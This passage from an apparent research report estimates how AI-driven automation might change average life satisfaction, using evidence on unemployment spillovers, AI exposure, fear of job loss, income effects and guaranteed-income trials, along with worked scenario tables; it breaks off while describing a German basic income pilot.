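Optimists point out that rich countries have already ended most work for children, who used to work on farms and in factories, and for old people, who used to work for as long as they could. In her earlier chapter *Artificial Intelligence, Income, Employment, and Meaning* (2019), Stevenson notes that few people regret either change. Both changes depended on growth and on government action, through child labour laws and public pensions that made long retirements affordable.

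Barnett and colleagues expect the same to happen to everyone else. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have an interest in the optimistic case. They argue that people came to see child labour as wrong once families no longer needed the money, and that future societies may see adult labour the same way. They also expect governments to share the gains, because public social spending in developed countries has risen from less than 10% of GDP in the early twentieth century to 15–35% today.

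Economists are more confident that automation will create enough wealth than that governments will share it. Stevenson describes a 2017 survey in which none of 41 leading American economists disagreed that robots and AI could create enough wealth to compensate workers for their lost wages. But the richest 1% of Americans increased their share of national income from around 10% in 1980 to nearly 20%, while the bottom half's share fell from 20% to 12%. Social spending can grow while income becomes more concentrated, so the trend Barnett and colleagues cite does not guarantee that most people's incomes will rise with GDP.

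The changes to childhood and old age also took generations. Children who went to school instead of work had no careers to give up, and most people who retired in the early twentieth century had already worked for decades. Stevenson distinguishes the long run, in which a new generation grows up with different expectations, from the short run, in which people in mid-career mourn the status they have lost. These changes are therefore good evidence that a norm of not working can take hold, but poor evidence about the first twenty years after AI replaces most jobs.

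High school also replaced work for American teenagers. It gave them a place to go every day, friends their own age and a new route to adult status. Much of that status came from the jobs that school led to, so without those jobs, young people would need other reasons to study.

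## Estimating the effect on people who keep their jobs

In the extreme scenario, 4.9 more adults in every hundred are unemployed in 2030, and about 53 are still working. If each of those 53 becomes just 0.05 points less satisfied, the national average falls by about 0.026 points, slightly more than if 4.9 people each lose 0.5 points. A forecast that counts only the people who lose their jobs could therefore leave out more than half of the harm. It could also leave out a benefit, since AI may make some jobs safer or more interesting.

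### How unemployment affects people with jobs

Di Tella, MacCulloch and Oswald (2000), in *Preferences over Inflation and Unemployment*, used surveys of 264,710 people in twelve European countries from 1975 to 1991. They calculated average satisfaction in each country and year, adjusting for people's circumstances, including whether they were unemployed. They then compared these averages with the national unemployment rate, adjusting for inflation and each country's long-run trend. Because the first step removes the personal loss of the unemployed, any remaining effect of the unemployment rate falls on the population as a whole.

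Each extra percentage point of unemployment lowered the average citizen's life satisfaction by about 0.02 on a 1–4 scale, or 0.067 points on a 0–10 scale. Becoming unemployed lowered a person's own life satisfaction by 0.33 on the 1–4 scale, or 1.1 points on the 0–10 scale. If one more person in a hundred loses a job, that person's own loss lowers the average by 0.0033 on the 1–4 scale, and the wider effect lowers it by about six times as much.

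This estimate is imprecise and may be too high for the accounting formula. It uses only 150 national averages, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.11 points. Di Tella and colleagues adjusted for people's income quartile, but that doesn't capture how far everyone's income fell in a recession. Some of the 0.067 may therefore reflect lost income, which the formula counts separately. *Happiness, Contentment and Other Emotions for Central Banks* (Di Tella and MacCulloch, 2007) found the same negative relationship among more than 600,000 Europeans.

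Unemployment might hurt people with jobs by bringing crime and higher taxes, which affect everyone, or by making workers fear for their own jobs. Luechinger, Meier and Stutzer (2009), in *Why Does Unemployment Hurt the Employed?*, separated these explanations by comparing workers with different job security. German civil servants are the most secure, because the state can dismiss them only if a court convicts them of a serious offence. The researchers used data from the German panel on 19,022 West German workers interviewed between 1984 and 2004, when regional unemployment ranged from 3.7% to 20.2%.

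When regional unemployment rose by one percentage point, private-sector workers became 0.036 points less satisfied on the 0–10 scale. Satisfaction fell by 0.025 points among public employees without civil servant status and did not fall among civil servants. Civil servants live with the same crime and taxes as everyone else, so most of the harm seems to come from job insecurity. For a private-sector worker, going from the lowest to the highest regional unemployment in the data corresponded to a drop of 0.60 points, about as much as becoming unemployed.

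Lower pay does not explain the gap between sectors, since Luechinger and colleagues adjusted for wages, household income and working hours. People choose their sector, and public employees were better educated and had been in their jobs longer, but the gap remained when Luechinger and colleagues allowed the effect of unemployment to vary with education, length of service, past unemployment and attitudes to risk. Workers' stated worries fit the same explanation, as only 2% of civil servants were very concerned about their job security, compared with 13% of other employees. American and European surveys gave similar but less precise results.

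In the German data, people with an unemployed partner were also substantially less satisfied, but the partner's job loss may not be the cause, because couples often share other troubles. Even a large effect on partners would change the national average little. If half of the 4.9 extra unemployed people had a partner who also lost 0.5 points, the average would fall by about 0.012 points, which is only a small part of the spillover.

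### What robots did to factory work

Researchers have studied industrial robots for longer than AI. *What do we know about automation at work and workers' wellbeing?* (Rohenkohl and Clarke, 2023) is a review of the evidence, written for the Pissarides Review, a British project on the future of work. Many of the studies use counts of robots by industry and country from the International Federation of Robotics. To estimate a region's exposure, researchers assume that each industry's robots were distributed across regions in proportion to the number of people each region employed in that industry at the start of the period. A region with many car workers therefore counts as highly exposed, even if its own factories bought few robots.

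Robots seem to make work physically safer. Gihleb and colleagues found fewer work injuries where exposure to robots was higher, and Gunadi and Ryu found better health among low-skilled Americans, who moved to less physical jobs. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Mental Health of Manufacturing Workers*, which uses Chinese data from 2018, found better mental health among workers exposed to AI, especially the low-skilled, partly because their working environment improved.

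The psychological results for robots are worse. Abeliansky and Beulmann found poorer mental health in German manufacturing industries with more robots, which they attribute to worries about jobs and the economy. Nikolova and colleagues found that robots reduced workers' autonomy and made their work feel less meaningful in 20 European countries. Antón and colleagues found that people also had to work harder. Rohenkohl and Clarke mostly report the direction of these effects, not their size, so a forecaster can't convert them into points of life satisfaction.

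Office workers would probably gain less than factory workers did, because they have few injuries to avoid, but they could have the same worries about their jobs. Other kinds of technology may have different effects. Makridis and Han found that Americans' life satisfaction rose with technological change, which they measured by the growth of intellectual property.

Surveys of workplaces that have adopted a new technology usually leave out people who lost their jobs because of it. Rohenkohl and Clarke rightly treat this as a weakness when judging automation's total effect. It is less of a problem for the spillover term, which covers only the people who stay. But these surveys also miss workers who disliked the technology enough to quit, so the people who remain may look happier than the original workforce would have been.

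### AI exposure and AI use

Researchers can score each occupation by how many of its tasks AI could do. This measure of exposure does not depend on a worker's personality, but it counts people who have never used AI as exposed. Researchers can instead ask workers whether they use AI. This measures actual use, but people who take up AI may already differ from those who do not.

According to *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* (Khan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026), a German panel study by Giuntella, König and Stella (2025) found no sizeable harm to wellbeing or mental health among workers in occupations exposed to AI. But workers who said they used AI tools were somewhat less satisfied with their lives and jobs. This does not show that AI lowered their satisfaction, because people who work under pressure may be more likely to try AI. *AI and Worker Well-Being* (Nakavachara, 2025) reports that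 self-rated health in the German study improved with exposure, perhaps because AI reduced physical strain.

Americans who use AI at work are more satisfied with their lives than those who don't. Bather, Cuevas and colleagues (2026), in *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress*, analysed a March 2026 survey that asked 6,238 employed adults which of eleven kinds of task they had used AI for. After adjusting for income, education and occupation, using AI for one standard deviation more tasks was associated with life satisfaction 0.11 standard deviations higher, or about 0.2 points. It was also associated with a 13% higher rate of loneliness, but psychological distress hardly differed. Users were much richer, with 42% living in households that earned at least 150,000 dollars, compared with 17% of non-users. The adjustment used broad income bands, so it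 may not fully account for this difference.

Finnish data show how much such comparisons can depend on who uses AI. *AI and Worker Well-Being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) uses a 2023 national survey of 5,742 employees. People who worked with AI were 0.13 points more satisfied with their jobs on a five-point scale. After the researchers adjusted for occupation, education, health and other differences, the gap shrank to 0.05 and could be due to chance. Users were still 0.12 standard deviations more engaged in their work. Only 9% of employees used AI themselves, so the survey could have missed a modest effect.

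The most positive results come from asking workers directly about AI's effect. In early 2022, before ChatGPT, the OECD surveyed manufacturing and finance workers in seven countries. Among workers at firms that had adopted AI, Nakavachara found that users were 13 percentage points more likely than non-users to say AI had improved mental health, and 21 points more likely to say it had made work more enjoyable. But users judged the effect on themselves, while non-users judged the effect on their colleagues. The analysis also combined "no effect" and "worsened" answers, so it can't show how many people AI harmed.

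Studies of stress also conflict. *AI and Stress* (Dang and Huynh, 2026) matched AI users in Finland with similar non-users and estimated that AI use raises the share of workers reporting stress by 4.4 percentage points, from about 17% to 22%. In Germany, *Artificial Intelligence and Worker Stress* (Koch and Lodefalk, 2025) found that AI and robots were associated with less stress among workers.

The effect probably also depends on what AI does at work, since an employee who uses AI to draft a report may feel differently about it from one whose shifts it assigns. Khan and colleagues studied software that takes over management tasks, using a 2024 survey of 8,065 employees across the EU. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to it was associated with 0.07 standard deviations lower wellbeing, measured by life evaluations and the ability to pay bills. Employer training in digital technology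 was associated with higher wellbeing, and that relationship was almost three times as strong.

### Fear before any job is lost

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, asked American workers how likely they were to lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20%. It was 25% among people who used AI at work and 18% among those who didn't, and each ten extra hours of use a week was associated with an answer 3.2 percentage points higher. But they found no significant change in layoffs or job advertisements in the more exposed occupations. Fear can therefore spread before unemployment rises, and a spillover estimate based only on the unemployment rate would miss it.

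Workers in Finland are less worried. In 2023, 7.8% of employees there thought technology might soon replace their work, almost the same share as in 2018. Bryson and colleagues suggest that Finland's welfare state and high level of trust may limit this fear.

People who fear automation are less satisfied on average, but the fear may not be the reason. Hinks found that Europeans who feared robots were less satisfied with their lives, and Bryson and colleagues found lower job satisfaction among Finns who expected to be replaced, whether or not their workplace used AI. A pessimistic person might both fear automation and rate their job poorly. Dull jobs are also easier to automate. Gorny and Woodard found lower satisfaction in automatable jobs in the United States and Europe, but the gap almost disappeared after they adjusted for how meaningful workers found their jobs. Adjusting for fear of job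 loss did not change the gap.

Schwabe and Castellacci (2020), in *Automation, workers' skills and job satisfaction*, used the spread of industrial robots to predict which Norwegian workers would fear replacement, and found that this fear lowered job satisfaction, mainly among the low-skilled. This method isolates the effect of fear only if robots affect satisfaction through fear alone. Robots also seem to change how meaningful and demanding the work is, so the estimate may include those effects too.

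We can estimate the size of this effect roughly from the German panel, in which people were already about 0.25 points less satisfied in the year before they lost their jobs. If a worker who sees a 20% chance of losing their job suffers a fifth of that drop, they lose 0.05 points. If all workers saw that risk, and 58% of adults work, the national average would fall by about 0.03 points even if nobody were laid off. Some of this worry may have replaced older worries about job loss. In 2024, American workers already put the chance of losing their job for any reason within a year at 13%.

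### A low, middle and high spillover

The unemployment studies give the best basis for a range, because they measure life satisfaction and cover large changes in insecurity. To fit the accounting formula, the loss has to be averaged over all adults:

- **Low: 0.01 points per extra percentage point of unemployment.** This is close to the German result for public employees as a whole (0.017 each) after spreading it over all adults. Oparina and colleagues' comparison of countries also implies about 0.01 after adjusting for social support and life expectancy.
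- **Middle: 0.02 points.** Private and public employees together lost about 0.03 points each in Germany, which comes to 0.017 when spread over all adults. Rounding up allows for partners. Without the social adjustments, the comparison of countries implies about 0.025.
- **High: 0.07 points.** This is Di Tella and colleagues' estimate for the average citizen, which may include some lost income.

The table multiplies these values by the rise in unemployment in each scenario. Unemployment hardly changes in the modest scenario, so its high value uses the 0.03 for fear instead. Workers have less to fear if losing a job harms them less, so the last three rows also apply the multipliers used earlier to adjust δ (0.85, 0.6 and 0.2).

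| Scenario | Rise in unemployment rate | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.1 points | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| Substantial | 0.8 points | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Extreme, wages only | 8.1 points | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Extreme, income shared | 8.1 points | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Work ends, norm unchanged | – | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Work ends, norm mostly gone | – | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

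*Points of life satisfaction lost, averaged over all adults.*

The last two rows need a different calculation, because no study covers a country where three quarters of workers have stopped working. Only about 14 in 100 adults would still have a job. We assume that each of them loses 0.3, 0.6 or 1.1 points before the multiplier is applied. These are the losses that the low, middle and high studies imply for a rise from the lowest to the highest unemployment in the German data. This leaves out any wider harm to society from so many people not working, such as more crime.

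In the extreme scenario, unemployed people's own losses lower the average by 0.025 points, and the middle estimate of the spillover is about six times that. The spillover would fall mainly on cognitive workers, since 17.9% of them are unemployed in that scenario. Electricians and cleaners, whose labour becomes scarce, might feel more secure.

None of these values comes from studies of generative AI. The surveys behind them mostly predate it, and they measure fear of ordinary unemployment, which usually rises when the economy shrinks. Studies of AI itself have found conflicting effects on worker satisfaction, and most compare different people at one date. We therefore set AI's effect on the quality of work to zero. But if AI made its users just 0.1 points more satisfied and half of workers used it, the national average would rise by about 0.03, more than the middle spillover in the substantial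 scenario.

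## Combining the estimates: a worked forecast

Some rough, illustrative break-even calculations show how much money it would take to offset joblessness. They use a δ of 0.7, between the middle and high estimates, and at first leave out spillovers.

Suppose someone loses their job and the government replaces all of their lost income. They are still 0.7 points less satisfied than before. To find the income that would make up for this, set β times the rise in log income equal to δ:

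**Income needed, as a multiple of previous income = e^(δ ÷ β) = e^(0.7 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 5.8**

A household that lived on 50,000 dollars would need about 288,000. This result is very sensitive to β, which is inside an exponential. The required income is 2.7 times the old income if β is 0.7, and 33 times if β is 0.2. No government is likely to pay most displaced workers several times their old income, so for one person, money is a poor substitute for a job unless δ is much lower than 0.7.

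Restoring a whole country's average satisfaction takes a smaller rise in income than compensating one person for losing a job. If ten more adults in every hundred lose their jobs, average satisfaction falls by 0.07 points. Everyone's income must then rise by a factor of e^(0.07 ÷ 0.4), or about 19%, to restore the average. With a β of 0.1, the factor is e^0.7, so everyone's income must roughly double. But restoring the average does not compensate the people who lost their jobs. After the 19% rise, each of them is still 0.63 points less satisfied than before the job losses, while the other ninety are each 0.07 points more satisfied.

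A ten-point rise in the official unemployment rate puts about six more adults in every hundred out of work. Without spillovers, an 11% rise in income would offset the resulting wellbeing loss of 0.042 points. The middle spillover estimate, 0.02 points for each percentage point of unemployment, raises the loss to 0.242 points, and incomes would then have to rise by 83% to offset it.

### Running the four scenarios

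In the extreme scenario with shared income, the middle values are 0.3 for β, 0.5 for δ and 0.02 for the spillover. Sharing the income reduces worry about money, so δ and the spillover are both multiplied by 0.85.

- **Income:** 0.3 × 0.281 = 0.084 points gained.
- **Unemployment:** 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.049 = 0.021 points lost.
- **Spillover:** 0.02 × 0.85 × 8.1 = 0.138 points lost.
- **Total:** about 0.07 points lost.

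The table repeats this calculation for every scenario. Its last two columns show the worst result (low β, high δ, high spillover) and the best (high β, low δ, low spillover). The high spillover is 0.07 per percentage point of unemployment, except in the modest scenario, where unemployment hardly changes. That scenario uses a flat 0.03 points, the estimate for fear of losing a job to AI, which accounts for nearly all of its worst result.

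| Scenario | Income | Unemployment | Spillover | Total, middle values | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest, shared | +0.005 | −0.000 | −0.002 | 0.00 | −0.03 | +0.01 |
| Modest, wages only | +0.002 | −0.000 | −0.002 | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Substantial, shared | +0.024 | −0.002 | −0.016 | +0.01 | −0.05 | +0.04 |
| Substantial, wages only | +0.004 | −0.002 | −0.016 | −0.01 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
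| Extreme, shared | +0.084 | −0.021 | −0.138 | −0.07 | −0.49 | +0.09 |
| Extreme, wages only | +0.002 | −0.024 | −0.162 | −0.18 | −0.61 | −0.09 |
| Work ends, norm unchanged | +0.208 | −0.129 | −0.050 | +0.03 | −0.26 | +0.31 |
| Work ends, norm mostly gone | +0.208 | −0.043 | −0.017 | +0.15 | −0.04 | +0.38 |

*Points of life satisfaction on the 0–10 scale, averaged over all adults, compared with a path without AI. Totals calculated before rounding.*

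In the modest and substantial scenarios, the change is too small for a survey to detect. Moving a question about finances within a survey can shift answers by almost half a point, far more than a change of 0.01.

With the middle values, the extreme scenario lowers satisfaction even if everyone's income rises by a third. Most of the loss falls on people who still have jobs. If households receive nothing from capital, satisfaction falls even with the most favorable values. A loss of 0.18 points is about a tenth of the gap in satisfaction between the average high-income country and the average lower-middle-income country, and the worst-case loss of 0.61 points is about 40% of that gap.

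If work ends and income is shared, satisfaction rises slightly on the middle values, and by more if people no longer expect each other to work. This looks better than the extreme scenario partly because the calculation assumes a generous government, which the 2030 scenarios do not always do. The spillover also leaves out any wider harm from mass joblessness, and if people still expect each other to work, just 0.03 points of such harm would cancel the gain. A country would probably pass through something like the extreme scenario first, so average satisfaction could fall for some years before it rose.

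The scenarios use different values of δ because they resemble the situations of different groups of jobless people. In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a Google DeepMind review, Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) compare today's unemployed to people in a future where AI takes some jobs but not others, and retirees to people who have chosen a long life after work. That supports using the full δ, or nearly all of it, in the extreme scenario, and a much lower value if most people choose to stop working. Chan and colleagues also cite an American poll in which 67% of respondents said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity, so the norm of working is unlikely to weaken by 2030.

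Their review also describes a harm that the formula leaves out. People who depend on a partner's income can find it harder to leave an unhappy relationship, and they are in trouble if that income stops. People living on payments from the state or from the owners of AI could be in a similar position. They might be satisfied in the year of the survey and still be at risk.

Readers who reject the assumptions about AI can enter their own in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an online version of Korinek and colleagues' model. It calculates growth and unemployment from assumptions about AI capabilities, and the results can go into the formula.

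### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Input changed | Extreme, income shared | Work ends, norm unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.07 | +0.03 |
| β = 0.1 | −0.13 | −0.11 |
| β = 0.6 | +0.01 | +0.24 |
| δ starts at 0.3 | −0.07 | +0.08 |
| δ starts at 0.9 | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| Low spillover | −0.01 | +0.05 |
| High spillover | −0.42 | −0.01 |
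| No reduction in δ or the spillover for secure income or company | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| Half of those who stop work do so gladly and lose nothing | – | +0.09 |

In the extreme scenario, the spillover affects the result far more than δ does, although researchers have studied δ much more. Raising δ from 0.3 to 0.9 changes the result by only 0.02 points, because only five more adults in a hundred are unemployed. Moving from the low to the high spillover estimate changes it by 0.41 points. The income gain equals the losses when each extra percentage point of unemployment lowers the average adult's wellbeing by about 0.009 points, slightly less than the low spillover estimate of 0.01.

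American data point towards the lower end. *New measures of the costs of unemployment* (Helliwell and Huang, 2011) used two large US surveys and found that a one-point rise in local unemployment affects people with jobs about as much as a 4% fall in household income. That is 0.016 points for each worker, or about 0.01 for each adult, at a β of 0.4 for individuals, and about 0.017 for each adult at the Swedish lottery estimate of 0.7. Since Korinek and colleagues' scenarios are also for the United States, the true total for the extreme scenario with shared income could be anywhere between the middle estimate of −0.07 and zero. But Helliwell and Huang measured ordinary differences in unemployment, and fear could spread further if people thought the lost jobs would never return.

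When work ends, β matters most. Doubling everyone's income adds 0.07 or 0.42 points depending on β, and the country ends up less satisfied than before at the lower value and clearly more satisfied at the higher one. δ matters next most, and it depends on the norm and on how many people leave work willingly.

### Who receives the money

The shared version assumes that every household's income rises by the same percentage. To see what happens if the percentages differ, suppose the average household has 100,000 dollars and the richest tenth of households receive 40% of all income. If we ignore differences within the two groups, each household in the top tenth has 400,000 dollars and each of the others has about 66,700. The extreme scenario adds 32,400 dollars per household.

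If the top tenth of households get all the gains, each receives 324,000 dollars and its log income rises by 0.59. Nobody else gains, so average log income rises by 0.059. If every household gets 32,400 dollars, log income rises by 0.40 for the lower nine tenths and by 0.08 for the top tenth, so the average rises by 0.36.

| Who gets the extra 32.4% of GDP | Change in average log income | Gain at β = 0.3 |
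|---|---|---|
| Every household gets the same number of dollars | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Every household gets the same percentage | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| The top tenth get three quarters | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| The top tenth get everything | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The third row is closest to what would happen without new policies. In the extreme scenario, all of the increase in GDP goes to the owners of capital, so shares of wealth are a better guide to who gains than shares of income. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) summarises a survey in which economists expected the richest tenth of Americans to hold 75% of wealth by 2030 if AI progress is rapid, up from 71.2% in 2025. The estimate in the third row is still probably too high, because many households outside the top tenth own almost no capital and would gain almost nothing.

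When we count income, unemployment and spillovers at their middle values, the extreme scenario lowers average satisfaction by 0.05 points if every household gets the same number of dollars and by 0.17 if the top tenth get everything. Most of that difference comes from the income term. The rest comes from our assumption that sharing income reduces money worries and spillovers.

### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to count lost income twice. A forecaster who used Winkelmann and Winkelmann's raw drop of 1.19 points as δ and also entered a halving of household income would predict a fall of about 1.47 points for each laid-off person, more than the men in their study reported. To check for this, a forecaster can add up all the losses for one laid-off person and compare the sum with the raw drop in a survey. The middle values give 0.5 + 0.28 = 0.78 points, close to the 0.77 that Clark and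 colleagues found for the first year of unemployment. The mistake would be worst in the scenario where work ends, because people there have lost no income.

Two studies can seem to disagree only because they use different scales. For individuals in the Gallup data, Oparina and colleagues get an income coefficient of 0.456 points after adjusting for country, year, age and sex. Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers report 0.232 standard deviations from a similar comparison. Dividing 0.456 by the standard deviation of 2.37 gives 0.19, which is much closer to 0.232. Putting 0.232 straight into the formula would roughly halve the gain from income. The same mistake with Di Tella and colleagues' 1–4 scale would turn a loss of 1.1 points into one of 0.33. An estimate several times smaller or larger than similar estimates is often in a different unit.

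Using an individual's β for a whole country is harder to spot, because 0.4 is a sound estimate for someone who gets richer while others do not. In the scenario where work ends, a β of 0.4 implies a gain of 0.28 points from doubled incomes, compared with 0.07 if the country's β is 0.1. Applying 0.4 to the past exposes the error, because it predicts a rise in American happiness after the Second World War that surveys did not record. The reverse mistake is to use a β of 0.1 for one laid-off worker, which makes losing half the household income look almost harmless.

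The fourth error is to stretch estimates far beyond the data behind them. Rich countries' β comes from economies that mostly grew by a few per cent a year. Korinek and colleagues calculate that at the extreme scenario's 15.4% growth, income per person would double every five years instead of every 35. People might enjoy the rise more than usual because they would have less time to get used to each step, or less if whole occupations disappeared before their members could retrain or if house prices rose as fast as pay. Nobody has data on this, so the range for the extreme scenario should be wider than the table shows.

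The same error gives an implausible result when the income gain is very large. Barnett and colleagues, whose company aims to automate all work, call a tenfold rise in GDP a very conservative estimate for full automation. If everyone's income rose tenfold, log income would rise by 2.3. With the unadjusted β of 1.21 for rich countries over time, average satisfaction in high-income countries would rise from 6.7 to 9.5, so almost everybody would have to say they were living close to the best life they could imagine. A β of 0.3 gives a more plausible gain of 0.7 points, but this forecast still assumes that a formula fitted to modest growth holds at incomes no large country has ever had.

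Finally, the average change may not match what happens to any one person. In the extreme scenario where households live on wages alone, the average falls by 0.18 points. Using the individual β of 0.4, an electrician whose pay is 34% higher gains 0.12. An accountant who keeps a job on 11.5% less pay loses 0.05, plus any loss from fear of layoffs. An accountant who is laid off and loses half the household income loses 0.78. Reporting only the average would hide the people who need help most. A forecast should therefore give results for separate groups, though group averages also hide variation, since nearly half of Germans who became unemployed reported no fall in satisfaction.

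### What expert forecasters expect

A forecaster can also compare the formula with people's direct predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with very good records in forecasting contests. Between 16 June and 7 July 2026, the panel predicted the world's average score on the Cantril ladder at different speeds of AI progress. According to the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the score was 5.44 in 2025. Most groups' median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 to 5.6, and no median was above 6.1, even with rapid progress.

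The forecasters' main reason was that the average has hardly moved in over a decade, despite the 2008 financial crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic and recent inflation. Those who expected a flat or lower score also thought that the wealth from AI would not be widely shared and that AI might cause a "crisis in human purpose".

The past trend is a good reason to doubt large predictions, but a stable world average can hide big changes within countries. American happiness, for example, fell in the recession of 2007–2009 and improved in the recovery. The average also weights every person equally, so it mostly reflects the most populous countries, and a crisis in a few rich countries barely moves it. The other two reasons match the distribution and joblessness terms in the formula.

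The panel's forecast implies a fairly low β. If the average person's real income grows by 3% a year until 2040, log income rises by 0.45. Assuming joblessness has no effect, a rise in the score from 5.44 to between 5.5 and 5.6 would then mean a β of about 0.13 to 0.36. Oparina and colleagues' estimate for countries worldwide over time, adjusted for social variables, is 0.57, which would put the score at about 5.7. The panel's forecast therefore implies that growth raises wellbeing less than the Gallup data for 2009–2019 suggest, and its β is closer to the low and middle values used here for rich countries.

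Another Forecasting Research Institute survey allows a check for the United States. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, according to Wladawsky-Berger's summary, they expected growth of 3.3% a year in 2030 and 3.5% in 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025. They expected unemployment to rise from 4% to 6%, and the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050.

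By 2050, the faster growth would add about 0.22 to log income, which would raise wellbeing by 0.07 points at a β of 0.3 if everyone shared in the growth. The extra unemployment would lower wellbeing by less than 0.01 points directly and by 0.04 through spillovers, leaving a gain of about 0.02. If all 7.6 adults in a hundred who left the labour force did so unwillingly and lost 0.5 points each, the gain would become a loss of about 0.02. Either way, wellbeing barely changes, as the panel expects for the world. The agreement is limited, however, because the economists forecast growth far below the 15.4% in the extreme scenario, on the assumption that very capable AI would change the economy slowly.

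That assumption may be too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that within nine months the panel had raised its expectations of AI's impact on society by 2040. These errors do not directly affect the satisfaction forecasts, which already include a rapid-progress scenario. But people who underestimate what AI can do may also underestimate how many jobs it will replace and how much income it will create.

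Medians also hide disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that across all the panel's questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from differences between experts. A median forecast of no change in satisfaction could therefore include some experts who expect a large rise and others who expect a large fall.

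The panel also answers a narrower question than a government would ask. The forecasts are for the whole world, but AI may first displace office workers in rich countries, while much of the world's population is poorer and may gain more from extra income. The scenarios specify how fast AI improves but not who receives the income or how many people lose their jobs. Each forecaster has to guess, so two people can give the same answer for opposite reasons. The forecasts also concern survey scores, so if people came to judge their lives by a higher standard, the forecasts would not show whether they were better off.

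### Longer lives and other gains outside the formula

The formula measures how satisfied people are at one date, so it leaves out the benefit of living longer, which may be one of AI's largest. The same panel expects American life expectancy, now 79 years, to reach 85 by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. It expects annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to fall from about 2.5 million in 2023 to 1.65 million in 2050 with slow progress and 500,000 with rapid progress. Many forecasters doubted that new treatments would matter much in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep people from getting treatment.

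Better health could also make people more satisfied while they are alive. Comparing countries, Oparina and colleagues found that each extra year of healthy life expectancy was associated with a score 0.029 points higher, holding income and other social variables constant. If the ten extra years were all healthy, that would add 0.29 points, about as much as doubling one person's income. But healthier countries may have other advantages that the comparison misses. For the 2030s, one or two extra years would add 0.03 to 0.06 points, enough to change the sign of some results in the table. A forecaster who uses the high β of 0.6 should not add this gain, because that value already includes health gains from growth.

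The extra years themselves matter more. Someone who lives 85 years at 6.7 points accumulates about 570 point-years (years multiplied by satisfaction), while someone who lives 95 years at 6.52, because AI has lowered satisfaction by 0.18 throughout, accumulates about 619. This treats 0 as the level at which an extra year of life adds nothing, which few people would accept. If that level were 2, the second life would still have the higher total, and the two would be equal only if it were about 5. So a forecast can show lower average satisfaction and still describe better lives overall, at least for people who live long enough to benefit.

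Free AI services are another possible gain, since GDP leaves out much of what people get from using AI at home. The panel thinks the average American chatbot user would want about 450 dollars a month to give up AI in 2026, and 1,500 a month in 2030 if progress is rapid. If the 2030 figure is counted as income, a household with one user and an income of 60,000 dollars a year would gain 0.08 points at a β of 0.3.

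That sum is probably far too high. A minority of heavy users pushes the average up, and the price people demand for giving something up may be a poor measure of how satisfied it makes them. In 2019 experiments, people valued search engines at about 17,530 dollars a year, yet American happiness did not rise as search engines spread. It is safer to leave this gain out of the main forecast and test whether including part of it would change the result.

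## Choosing among cash policies

Average life satisfaction in the extreme scenario depends partly on who gets the extra income. A government could share it by paying everyone the same amount, paying only people who are poor or out of work, topping up the wages of people who had to take worse jobs, or giving everyone shares in the companies that profit from AI. Each choice also affects how much people work. The best evidence comes from trials of guaranteed income, which gives a selected group regular cash without work conditions.

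### A thousand dollars a month in Texas and Illinois

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 3,000 people aged 21 to 40, most with household incomes below twice the poverty line. From November 2020 to October 2023, a random third received $1,000 a month and the rest $50, whether or not they worked. About 96% of participants answered the last main survey, so dropout is unlikely to have skewed the results much.

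In the first year, recipients were more satisfied with their lives and in better moods than the comparison group. The gains were smaller in the second year, and by the end recipients scored slightly lower than the comparison group, but these later differences could be due to chance. Over the whole trial, with half the weight on the third year, the estimated effect of the payments on life satisfaction was −0.04 points on the 0–10 scale (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.06). Vivalt and colleagues report that Miller and colleagues (2024), who studied the same people's health, found that mental health improved in the first year and was back at its earlier level by the second.

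The result looks less surprising when income is measured in logs. The payments equalled 40% of participants' household income before the trial, but those incomes then rose quickly, from about 30,000 dollars to 48,000 in the comparison group. Recipients' households also earned about 3,200 dollars a year less than they otherwise would have, because they worked less. Their total income was therefore only about 17% higher than the comparison group's, a gain of 0.16 in logs. At a β of 0.4 this should add 0.06 points, which is at the top of the trial's interval. The Swedish lottery estimate of 0.7 implies 0.11 points, which is above that interval. The effect may also have faded partly because 1,000 dollars a month was a smaller share of household income in the third year than in the first.

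### Twelve hundred euros a month in Germany

Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, and updated it in March 2026. The association Mein Grundeinkommen paid 107 people 1,200 euros a month, tax-free, for three years from spring 2021. About 140,000 private donors provided the money, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*. A comparison group of 1,580 received only small sums for completing surveys. Participants were aged 21 to 40, lived alone when they joined and had net incomes between 1,100 and 2,600 euros a month.

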